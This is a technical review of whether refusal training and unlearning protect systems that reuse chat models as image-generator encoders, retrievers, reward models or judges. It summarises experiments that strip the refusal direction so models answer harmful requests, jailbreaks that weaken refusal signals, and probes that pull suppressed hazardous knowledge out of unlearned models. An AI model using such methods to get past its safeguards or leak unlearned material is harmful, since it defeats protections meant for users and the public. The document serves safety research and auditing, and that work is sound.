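# Whether safety properties survive when a language model is reused as a component of a larger system

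## What a larger system takes from a chat model

A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to answer users in conversation. Most also train it to refuse harmful requests, so that it responds to a question about building a bomb with an apology and no instructions. Some also alter the model so that it forgets dangerous knowledge. Both measures, like filtering dangerous texts out of the training data, are safeguards, meaning changes to a model that aim to prevent harm.

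Language models have uses besides chat. Many image generators contain one that processes the user's prompt and passes its internal numbers to the network that draws the picture. Search systems use one to turn queries and documents into vectors. Developers also use language models to score the output of other models, often as a step in training them. In these roles the language model is a component, because its output goes to another program instead of a user. A developer who reuses a chat model this way gets its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, including any changes that safety training made to them. Whether those changes still provide protection depends a good deal on what the larger system takes from the model.

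### From a prompt to a reply

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, one layer at a time. The vector for token $i$ after layer $l$ is that token's hidden state, $h_i^{(l)}$.

Inside a layer, a step called attention moves information between tokens. The layer computes three vectors from each token's state (a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$) and updates token $i$ with a weighted sum of values:

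$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The condition $j \le i$ makes the attention causal, meaning each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. After attention, a small network processes each token's vector separately.

To produce a reply, the model multiplies the top-layer state of the last token, $h_{\text{last}}$, by a matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities, $\text{softmax}(W h_{\text{last}})$. A program samples one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it samples an end marker.

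This has two consequences for reuse. First, the hidden states of the prompt are complete before the reply begins, and because attention is causal, nothing the model writes later can change them, even a refusal. Second, a state at layer 20 depends only on the weights up to that layer. If safety training had changed only the layers above layer 20, or only $W$, a system that takes its states from that layer would get the same states as it would without that training. It therefore helps to distinguish the readout, the quantity that the rest of the system takes from the model, from the pathway, the computation from the input to that readout. One model can have several pathways, and a safeguard may lie on only some of them.

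### What refusal training and unlearning change

Refusal training is fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) that makes a model decline harmful requests in its written reply. In the simplest version, developers pair harmful prompts $x$ with suitable refusals $y$ and adjust the weights to minimise

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which makes each token of the refusal more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. Other versions rank or score whole replies. All of them target the reply, and none of them says what the hidden states of the prompt should look like. But the reply's probabilities depend on every layer, so fine-tuning can adjust weights in every layer, and the same weights compute the prompt's hidden states. Those states will normally shift too, by an amount and in a direction that the objective leaves open. The shift could be large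 and early in the stack, or it could be slight until just before the first word of the reply. A model can also register that a request is harmful separately from preparing to refuse it, which makes the outcome harder still to guess from the objective.

Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model. Some methods make the model worse at predicting texts on the unwanted topic. Others push the hidden states for those texts away from their old values at a chosen layer. Developers usually add a second objective to preserve performance on everything else.

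After unlearning, a model may answer questions about a dangerous virus badly either because the information is gone from its hidden states (erasure) or because it is still there but doesn't reach the written answer (suppression). The difference hardly matters to someone typing questions into a chat window, but it matters a great deal to a system that takes hidden states directly, since that system may still be able to use suppressed information.

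### The readout of each use

A text encoder runs the prompt through the model once, without generating any text, and passes on the hidden states of all the prompt tokens at layer $l$, $(h_1^{(l)}, \ldots, h_n^{(l)})$. The receiving network is usually a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step while attending to these vectors. *Semantic Routing* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field moved from older encoders such as CLIP and T5, which were never chat models, to large language models. It reports that systems usually use a single layer, most often the next-to-last. Systems can also blend layers, as $\sum_l \alpha_l\, \text{LN}(h^{(l)})$, where LN rescales each layer's states to a common size and the non-negative weights $\alpha_l$ sum to one.

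Developers of image generators choose which language model layer to use based on picture quality. In *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained image generators that differed only in their text encoder or in how they extracted its states, and scored how well the pictures matched the prompts. With the language model Mistral-7B as the encoder, the top layer scored 0.675, the next-to-last 0.710, a middle layer 0.725 and a rescaled average of all layers 0.769. With T5 as the encoder, the score was 0.741. Developers therefore have an incentive, unrelated to safety, to take states from further down, away from the layers closest to the reply.

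An embedding model reduces a text to one vector, for instance by averaging the vectors $h_i$ of its $n$ tokens, $e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i$. A search system then compares a query with a document by cosine similarity, $e_q \cdot e_d / (\lVert e_q \rVert \lVert e_d \rVert)$, which is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. *LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) describes how to turn a chat model into an embedding model in three steps. The first removes the causal restriction, so that every token attends to every other. The second trains the model to fill in masked words. The third runs each sentence through the model twice, with different random parts of the network switched off each time, and trains the model to produce similar vectors for the same sentence and dissimilar vectors for different sentences.

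The extra training is necessary. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 44.0 on a broad embedding benchmark with causal attention, 30.6 when that restriction was removed, and 56.2 after both training stages. Each stage ran for only a thousand steps on sentences from English Wikipedia, and the training took a few hours on one graphics processor. None of the text was chosen to teach or undo refusal. But two-way attention alone changes nearly all the hidden states, so an LLM2Vec model processes text differently from its parent even where their weights are the same.

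A reward model scores a response with a single number. To build one, developers take the original model and replace the matrix $W$, which turns the model's states into word predictions, with a single vector $w$. The rest of the network starts out unchanged. The score is $r = w \cdot h_{\text{last}}$, where $h_{\text{last}}$ is the state at the end of the prompt and response together. Developers then train the whole model on pairs of responses that people or other models have ranked, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

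A judge keeps $W$. It writes its verdict as ordinary text, or the surrounding program takes the probabilities of the verdict tokens, for example $p(\text{yes}) / (p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no}))$. *Semantic Routing* used Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct as the text encoder and a much larger model from the same family, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Instruct, to judge the pictures. The judge is the only component discussed here that can still write a refusal.

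| Use | What the rest of the system takes | Formula | Further training normally added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Sampled text | Draw from $\text{softmax}(W h_{\text{last}})$, append, repeat | None |
| Text encoder | Hidden states of all prompt tokens | $(h_1^{(l)}, \ldots, h_n^{(l)})$ | None for the language model; the image generator trains on its states |
| Embedding model | One pooled vector per text | $e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i$, compared by cosine | Training on similar and dissimilar texts, sometimes with two-way attention |
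| Reward model | A score | $w \cdot h_{\text{last}}$ | Training on ranked pairs of responses, with a new $w$ |
| Judge | A written verdict, or verdict probabilities | $\text{softmax}(W h_{\text{last}})$ at the verdict | Often none; some developers fine-tune for grading |

### Which states image generators keep

Released systems differ in which tokens and which layer of the text encoder they take states from. Qwen-Image, an open image generator from Alibaba, is the best documented case. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), it uses the top-layer states of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles both text and images, and keeps that model's weights frozen while the image generator is trained. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, which describes widely used software for running image generators, specifies the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version, which is the chat model.

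Qwen-Image wraps the prompt in a chat template: a system message with an instruction to describe the image in detail, the user's turn containing the prompt, and the markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system discards the states of everything before the prompt and keeps those of the prompt tokens and the five template tokens after it. For the prompt "An apple", the image generator receives seven vectors, two for the words and five for the template. The discarded system message still influences the prompt tokens' states, because those tokens attended to it.

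The fifth of those template vectors is $h_{\text{last}}$, the top-layer state of the last token before the assistant's reply. In a chat, the same model would compute the first word of its reply from this vector. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of harmful text requests, but that figure doesn't measure how often it would refuse when instructed to describe an image. If a coming refusal is detectable at any position, it should be detectable at this one, and Qwen-Image passes this vector on.

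It is doubtful that the prompt-specific information in the template states affects the picture. Li and colleagues averaged the template states over 100 prompts and substituted the average for the template states of 40 other prompts. The vectors changed by about a third of their length, yet the median similarity between the old and new pictures was 0.99. A few pictures changed drastically, and a stronger setting for following the prompt mostly repaired them. The template positions receive a great deal of attention inside the image generator, but the content they hold there comes from the picture in progress, not from the encoder. These results cover only ordinary prompts for ordinary objects. A state that leads up to a refusal might lie much further from the average, so replacing it could matter more.

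Other systems use different models and layers. *Z-Image* (2025) uses a frozen Qwen3-4B for both the base model and the faster Z-Image-Turbo. A script for running it, *z image*, applies the chat template and takes the output of the next-to-last layer. FLUX.2, from Black Forest Labs, uses a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and keeps the states for the whole template, including the system message. Hugging Face's *Flux2* page lists the default layers as 10, 20 and 30 for FLUX.2, and 9, 18 and 27 for the smaller FLUX.2 Klein. In *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026), Klein's encoder is Qwen3-4B.

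| System | Language model inside | States taken | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | Top layer; prompt and five template tokens | *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, Li and colleagues |
| Z-Image, Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen3-4B | Next-to-last layer | *Z-Image*, *z image* |
| FLUX.2 | Mistral 3, 24B | Layers 10, 20 and 30; whole template | Hugging Face, Li and colleagues |
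| FLUX.2 Klein | Qwen3-4B | Layers 9, 18 and 27 | Hugging Face, *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* |
| LLM2Vec (embedding) | Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mean over the tokens | BehnamGhader and colleagues |

The practice continues with newer models. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a frozen Qwen3-VL in the same role, and *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which uses Qwen3-VL-8B, calls freezing the encoder typical. The video generator HunyuanVideo-1.5 uses the third-from-last layer by default, according to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026).

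FLUX.2 can use the same Mistral model both to write text and to encode it. In an optional step, the model writes a longer version of the user's prompt, which it then encodes for the image generator. Because the model generates text in this step, it could in principle refuse, and the system would then generate an image from the refusal.

### What it means for a safeguard to survive

A chat model reused as the text encoder of an image generator cannot write a refusal, whatever its hidden states contain, because the system never samples text from it. Refusal training did change the model's weights, so it may also have changed the hidden states in ways that affect the picture, but it may not have. Knowing that the encoder was safety-trained is therefore not enough to tell whether the image generator inherits any safety.

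The question of whether a safeguard survives is more useful when split into three. These questions concern a language model with the safeguard, the same model without it, and a set of harmful inputs.

1. Does the safeguard alter the states that the system reads, at the layer and tokens it reads them from?
2. Does the next component act on the difference?
3. Is the whole system's harmful output lower than in a matched comparison, meaning a test of two systems that differ only in whether this one component has the safeguard?

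A change in the vectors that a chat model passes to an image generator may not change the pictures much. In the template experiment on Qwen-Image, a sizeable change in the vectors left most pictures almost the same. Image generators can, however, respond to safety-related changes in what they receive. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, added a fixed vector to the encoder states of several generators, including Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, and got fewer unsafe pictures. But they chose that vector for this purpose and could make it as strong as they liked, whereas refusal training is not guaranteed to change the encoder states in a way that has the same effect.

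A yes to the second question doesn't settle the third, because the next component may respond to the safeguard by producing a different harmful picture, or a worse-looking one. When the encoder is frozen, developers train the image generator on the states of the safety-trained model. If refusal training moved all the states for violent prompts to a new region, and the training pictures include violent ones, the generator can learn to map that region to violent pictures. A matched comparison therefore comes in two versions. One swaps the encoder under a finished image generator, which takes little compute but gives the generator states it wasn't trained on. The other trains a new generator for each encoder.

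Wang and colleagues did the latter for picture quality, and each of their generators took about a week on 32 graphics processors. One of their comparisons comes close to testing the effect of chat training. With top-layer states, Mistral-7B scored 0.675 and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.690, while random variation in the scoring was at most 0.003. Chat training therefore seems to have some effect on the pictures, but the score measures how well they follow prompts, not whether they are harmful.

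The same three questions apply to the other components, which produce a ranking, a score or a verdict instead of a picture. There is already a discouraging sign for search. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) conclude in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* that the safety training of LLM2Vec's parent model transfers poorly to retrieval.

Sometimes a chat model's safeguards survive in a larger system where they cause problems. The Qwen-Image developers used a language model to caption their training pictures, and they needed a filter to remove refusals such as "Sorry, I cannot provide a caption for this image." Without the filter, the image generator would have learned to associate that sentence with whatever was in the picture. Refusals also cause problems when a model is used to grade harmful replies. If it declines to discuss the material,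 the system gets no verdict on the cases the model was meant to judge.

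## Experiments on how models recognise harm and refuse

Refusal training is designed to change a model's written reply, but most models used as components never write one. Any effect the training has on them must come through their hidden states. Several groups have studied what these states contain in chat models and which part of them refusal depends on.

### Directions, probes and interventions

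The usual starting point is a direction, a vector in the space of hidden states along which some property varies. Researchers pick two sets of prompts that differ in the property, run the model on both, and subtract one average state from the other. With harmful prompts $D^+$ and harmless prompts $D^-$, the direction at layer $l$ and token $i$ is

$$v_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_i^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_i^{(l)}(x).$$

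The position of a new prompt's state along $v$ then indicates how strongly the prompt has the property. Researchers compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 when they are at right angles.

The subtraction captures everything that differs between the two sets. A chat model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones, so a direction computed from those sets could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture. The result also depends on the layer and the token, and some of the disagreements below arise because researchers used different layers or tokens.

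A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as "harmful", from a model's hidden states. If it does well on new prompts, the states contain information about the label, but the model may not use that information.

To test whether it does, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the states while the model runs, or remove the part of the states that lies along it, and see whether the output changes. They use a random direction of the same size as a control, since any large disturbance can change a model's output. These interventions measure what a behaviour depends on, but only for the prompts and the kind of output that the researchers score, which is text in nearly all the experiments below.

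### One refusal direction, then several

The best-known result of this kind is from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues' *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, using only the template tokens that follow the instruction. They then kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

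The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". On this account, refusal in all 13 models depended on one dimension out of thousands. It would then be easy to check whether the refusal signal reaches another readout by measuring how far the states that the system takes from the model lie along that direction.

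A single direction is enough to control refusal, but later work found many directions that can each do so. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 result by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found that these directions form cone-shaped families.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models. These included refusals of hate speech and help with crimes, as well as refusals of questions too vague to answer, requests that need abilities the model lacks, and requests that treat it as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0. The directions for refusals on safety grounds were more similar to one another than to those for refusals over missing information.

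Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. The models refused more prompts, both harmful and harmless, and the refusals differed mainly in wording. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human, and the direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. At the strengths used in the main comparison, the models refused almost everything, which left little room for the directions to differ. Removing the safety direction was more informative, because it nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the other kinds of request.

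The single-direction account of refusal fails even for harmful requests in at least one model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tried three directions on GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. One direction reversed 4% of refusals on new requests, one reversed none, and one reversed refusals only by making the text incoherent. So if an auditor measures a single refusal direction in an encoder's states and finds nothing, refusal training may still have left other traces.

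### Recognising harm without refusing

Testing whether a direction represents harm or refusal requires harmful prompts that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of mistake in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They checked whether the model's hidden states in these cases resembled those for harmful instructions that it refused or those for harmless ones that it answered.

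Zhao and colleagues compared models' hidden states at two positions in the prompt. At the last token of the instruction, the hidden states for a harmful request tended to resemble those for other harmful requests, even when the model went on to answer it. At the last template token, just before the reply, harmful requests that the model answered had hidden states like those of other answered requests. In Llama 2, the directions from these two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Models also refused less when prompts lacked the template tokens after the instruction, which suggests that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens.

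Adding either direction to a harmless instruction made the models refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. After each instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, where the correct answer is "Certainly", adding the refusal direction produced "No".

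A reader of the authors' blog post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The authors replied that the refusal direction seems to elicit words that express refusal, and that whether models have a more general concept of declining is an open question. If they are right, the direction is closely tied to the wording of the reply, and so is less likely to matter to a system that doesn't use the model's text output.

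The test has had mixed results on newer models. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding a harm direction flipped 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. An apparent effect in Llama-3.1-8B disappeared in a repeat that held the size of the change fixed and included a random direction. The separation between recognising harm and refusing has more support than this causal test of it.

How closely the harmfulness and refusal directions align also varies by layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and the refusal direction at the template tokens, for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The two directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32. They separated in layers 20 to 28, and were nearly at right angles by layer 27. A system that uses hidden states from a middle layer may therefore get only a general signal that something is wrong with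 the prompt, while one that uses a late layer gets separate signals for harmfulness and refusal.

Chua and colleagues then studied jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal training. Prompts that gave the model a persona weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Rewritten harmful requests did the reverse, and requests disguised as code weakened both signals. Once the model started to answer, the harmfulness signal came back strongly for the persona and rewritten prompts and moderately for the code prompts. The model continued to answer even though this signal indicated harm in its own text.

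To close this gap, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the models so that harmful prompts and replies would activate both directions together. Across four jailbreaks, the average success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Llama, the two directions moved closer together in layers 25 to 28, where the training applied, and in the layers above. The angle between them barely changed in lower layers, though other aspects of those layers, which the study didn't measure, may have changed. This safeguard therefore helps a lot in chat but may have almost no effect on an image generator that reads a lower layer.

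### What refusal depends on

If recognising harm and refusing are separate, it should be possible to disturb one and leave the other alone. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by removing the refusal direction and measuring both refusal and moral judgment, the latter with 48 scenarios in which the model had to choose between two verdicts. For OLMo-3-7B, on a set of borderline and harmful requests, refusal fell from 0.25 to 0.00 while accuracy on moral judgment was 0.73, against 0.75 without the intervention. A second set contained only harmful requests that had played no part in computing the direction, and here the models differed:

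| Model | Refusal rate, before and after | Moral judgment, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.575 → 0.000 | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 → 0.000 | 0.875 → 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.900 → 0.475 | 0.75 → 0.604 |

The changes in judgment for OLMo and Qwen are within the range that random directions produce, but the drop for Llama is outside it, since random directions left Llama's accuracy at about 0.747. In Llama, refusal and moral judgment seem to share some mechanisms, and removing one direction disrupts both without eliminating refusal.

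Reblitz-Richardson wrote matched pairs of requests, such as planning to embezzle an employer's funds and planning to handle them honestly, and copied parts of the hidden state from one into the model's run on the other. In OLMo, copying the part that represents moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgment but only 24% of the full effect on refusal. A single harm direction accounted for about the same share of the refusal effect. In Llama, the shares were 79% for judgment and 85% for refusal. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend on a narrow signal of harm, while Llama's seem to depend on a broader representation of the request's moral content. The contrast is not settled, because the OLMo result for refusal is based on 42 pairs and the uncertainty interval for a related comparison of the two effects includes zero.

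The effect of removing the direction also depends on how it is removed. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the same direction from OLMo in a different way, the refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 0.62 to 0.78. The model switched from answering to refusing on 33 of 100 requests and from refusing to answering on 17. Random directions caused no switches, so this direction clearly affects refusal in OLMo.

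OLMo's developers also released versions of the model from earlier in training, so Reblitz-Richardson could trace which stage each ability came from. The directions for moral content were mostly formed by the end of pretraining, before any safety training, and later training rotated them by only about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had a cosine of just 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the pretrained model, an angle of about 81 degrees. If other models are similar, a component built from a chat model will usually be able to tell harmful content from harmless, but it would have had much of that ability without safety training.

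### Readable information and information the model uses

Information about harm is easy to extract from a model's internal state. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained small networks, called probes, to detect harmful content from the final-layer state of the last token in Llama-3.1-8B. Their F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful cases found, was 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0. On AEGIS, the probe with 12.6 million parameters scored slightly higher than WildGuard, a dedicated safety classifier with 7 billion parameters, which scored 82%.

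The 99% figure covers only the plain prompts in WildJailbreak, not the disguised jailbreak prompts. The experiment used only one model and one layer. Each probe was a six-layer network, so a high score doesn't show that the information is represented simply enough for another component to pick up.

Even a very accurate probe may reveal more about the text than about the model. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, a study of language models that use tools, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) trained probes to pick out the harmful requests on which a model called its tool. The probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier given only short strings of characters from the request scored 0.97 to 0.98. A probe that had not been trained on harmless requests about the same topics, such as requests for fact-checking, flagged 91% to 100% of them as harmful.

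Other evidence supports using hidden states to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal and tested it on jailbreaks that use persuasion. With Qwen2, it classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. The signal also hardly changed when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. This makes it useful for monitoring, but a probe could also find the signal in a model that no longer refuses.

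The reason is clearest for a readout that is a single number. Suppose a component computes $w \cdot h$ from a state $h$, and harmfulness varies along the direction $v$. Making the state more harmful by an amount $\alpha$ changes the output to

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\,(w \cdot v).$$

If $w$ is at right angles to $v$, the last term is zero and the output stays the same, however well a probe can read harmfulness from $h$. Image generators and chat models compute something more complicated, but the same thing can happen. A probe shows that some function of the state reveals harm, but not that the next component computes anything like that function. In the persona jailbreaks, even the chat model's own reply fails to reflect that function.

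### From written refusals to tool calls

The strongest evidence that refusal training can carry over to another kind of output comes from the same tool-use study. Nawal and colleagues gave seven chat models a tool for fetching web pages, asked them to open a given page and use it for one of 296 harmful tasks, and checked whether they called the tool. Written refusals did not reliably predict whether a model would call it, since 33.6% of harmful calls came with a refusal in the same turn.

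They then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. None of the training examples mentioned a tool, and none of the harmful tasks appeared in the test. The rate of harmful calls nevertheless dropped in three of the models, by 19.6 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 61.5 for Mistral-Nemo-12B. These three models still called the tool on 95% to 99% of harmless requests.

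In the other four runs, Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls, but its harmless calls fell to 80.7%. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool, and Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated tool-call tokens and called the tool on 99% of harmful requests. Nawal and colleagues used one training recipe and one random seed per model, so it is hard to say how much of this variation comes from the models. They also compared each model with its version before fine-tuning, not with a copy fine-tuned on the harmless examples alone.

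Before fine-tuning, the researchers added each model's text-refusal direction to its states and counted tool calls, which gave some indication of where the training would work. Relative to a random direction, calls fell by 5.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 33.3 in Hermes-3 and 71.4 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. The three models rank in the same order by the later effect of training. In Qwen2.5-7B, calls rose by 11.9 points. With only three models, the matching order could be a coincidence, but it would also be expected if the training works through a pathway that refusing and calling tools share in some models.

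However, a tool call is still text, which the model samples token by token from $\text{softmax}(W h_{\text{last}})$, just as it samples a refusal. The experiment shows that refusal training can carry over to a different decision made through the same readout. It is weaker evidence that the training would carry over to a system that takes the hidden states and discards $W$.

### What this predicts for each readout

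These experiments measure internal states and written output in chat models given chat prompts, and none tests a finished pipeline. They therefore support only predictions about image generators, search systems and reward models.

Which tokens a text encoder keeps should matter a good deal. States at the prompt tokens probably carry information about harm, while refusal should be most visible at the template tokens after the prompt. Qwen-Image keeps the template tokens and reads the top layer, so it is likely to receive a refusal signal if one forms under its instruction to describe an image. A system that drops the template tokens would lose most of that signal. Either way, nothing built into the image generator would make it respond by drawing something harmless, unless someone adds a direction chosen for that purpose, as Poppi and colleagues did.

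An embedding model that averages over $n$ tokens should dilute refusal further. If refusal training shifts the state of one token by $\delta$, the average moves by only $\delta / n$. Information about harm is spread more widely and could survive, but it may not help. Write each text's vector as $e = u + a\hat{v}$, where $\hat{v}$ is a harmfulness direction of length 1 and $u$ is the rest, at right angles to it. The comparison between a query and a document then contains

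$$e_q \cdot e_d = u_q \cdot u_d + a_q a_d.$$

When a query and a document are both harmful, $a_q$ and $a_d$ are both large, so recognising harm would tend to raise the similarity between the query and the document. Unless further training counteracts this, recognising harm well could make a retriever slightly better at finding harmful documents.

A reward model reads the state after a complete response, and Chua and colleagues found a harmfulness signal in the tokens of harmful responses, so that signal should be available to the new vector $w$. Whether a harmful response gets a lower score depends on the sign and size of $w \cdot v$, which the ranked pairs used in training largely determine. If those pairs are ranked only by helpfulness, these experiments provide no evidence that the parent model's tendency to refuse would lower the scores of harmful responses.

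A judge still uses the readout that refusal training targets, so both recognition and refusal can affect its verdict, possibly in opposite directions. In the test with the appended question, the refusal direction pushed the model towards "No" even when the correct answer was that the request could cause harm. A judge asked whether a reply is harmful faces a similar question, and a tendency to refuse might lead it to answer "not harmful". The answer format could also matter. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) measures the refusal direction in questions that a model must answer with a single letter.

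## Theory and probing studies of unlearned models

Developers usually check unlearning by asking the model questions, but a model can answer wrongly whether the knowledge was erased or only suppressed. If a larger system reads the model's hidden states, suppression that happens after the layer it reads does not protect it.

### The information argument

Mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, measures how much learning $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. It is zero when the two are unrelated. Let $S$ be a fact that a model picked up in training, $H$ the hidden states for a question about it, and $Y$ the model's answer. If $S$ affects $Y$ only through $H$, then

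$$I(S;Y) \le I(S;H).$$

Processing $H$ can lose information about $S$ but cannot add any, so if $H$ contains no information about $S$, neither does the answer $Y$. But an update that reduces $I(S;Y)$ to zero can leave $I(S;H)$ as high as before.

Suppose a fictional author was born in one of two cities, each equally likely beforehand, and the training data revealed which. $S$ is then one fair bit. Suppose also that $H$ takes one of two values and matches $S$ 95% of the time, whichever city is correct. This gives

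$$I(S;H) = 1 + 0.95\log_2 0.95 + 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.71 \text{ bits}.$$

If the model's last step is changed so that it always answers "I don't know", $I(S;Y)$ is 0 bits and questioning cannot reveal the city. But $H$ is unchanged, and another readout that maps its two values to the two cities still names the right one 95% of the time.

Real models complicate this because they store facts in the weights of many layers. If a later layer supplies a fact, the states at an earlier layer may not contain it yet, so a component that reads those states could miss the fact whether or not the model has unlearned it.

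Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, turn the argument into two bounds for the last step of a language model, the multiplication of the top-layer state by $W$. They pick a direction $v$ and write the state as

$$H = r_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,v + \xi.$$

Here $r_0$ is the average state, $\mu_S$ is the part along $v$ that depends on the secret, $\zeta$ is other variation along $v$, and $\xi$ is everything at right angles to $v$. The paper calls $v$ $\varepsilon$-insensitive if moving the state one unit along it changes all token scores by the same amount, to within $\varepsilon$. Adding the same amount to every token score leaves the softmax output unchanged, so when $\varepsilon$ is small, moving along $v$ hardly affects the output.

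The proof assumes that $\zeta$ is Gaussian with variance $\tau^2$, and that $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are independent of the secret and of the context $C$, meaning the prompt and the reply so far. With $Y$ as the next token, the bounds are

$$I(S;H) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Y \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

$N$ is the entropy power, which equals the variance if $\mu_S$ is Gaussian. With a variance of 1, $\tau = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the state contains at least 1.16 bits about the secret, while the next token contains at most 0.00014 bits. Changing $W$ alone can reduce the upper bound to zero without changing the lower bound.

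These assumptions are hard to reconcile with a real language model. A network without added randomness computes its state exactly from the context, so $\zeta$ cannot be independent of the context and the secret. A secret with finitely many possible values, such as the author's birthplace, also has zero entropy power, which makes the lower bound zero.

A more serious problem is that the lower bound counts information that comes from the question. If a state records only which question the user asked, someone with a list of answers could use the state to look up the right one, even if the model never learned that answer. The birthplace example avoids all of these problems, so suppression without erasure is possible. Only experiments can show whether actual unlearning methods produce it.

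### Probes that write answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested this with probes that generate text. For each layer, they trained a copy of the unlearned model's $W$ to predict answers from that layer's states, using 80% of the questions the model was meant to forget. They then scored the probe's answers to the other 20%.

Most of the unlearning methods tested target the model's replies, while RMU alters its hidden states directly. GradDiff makes unwanted answers less probable while preserving other answers, and NPO and SimNPO do something similar with techniques from preference training. SAM and SURE aim to make unlearning harder to undo.

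| Benchmark and model | Material to forget | Methods probed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 400 questions about 20 fictitious authors | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Almost all methods leaked more from hidden states than from the output |
| MUSE-News, Llama-2-7B | 100 news articles and 100 questions about the news | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | The output reproduced almost none of the articles, but probes recovered parts of them at several layers |
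| WMDP-Bio, Zephyr-7B | Hazardous biology | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Output scores were near zero for all but RMU, but probes recovered substantial content |

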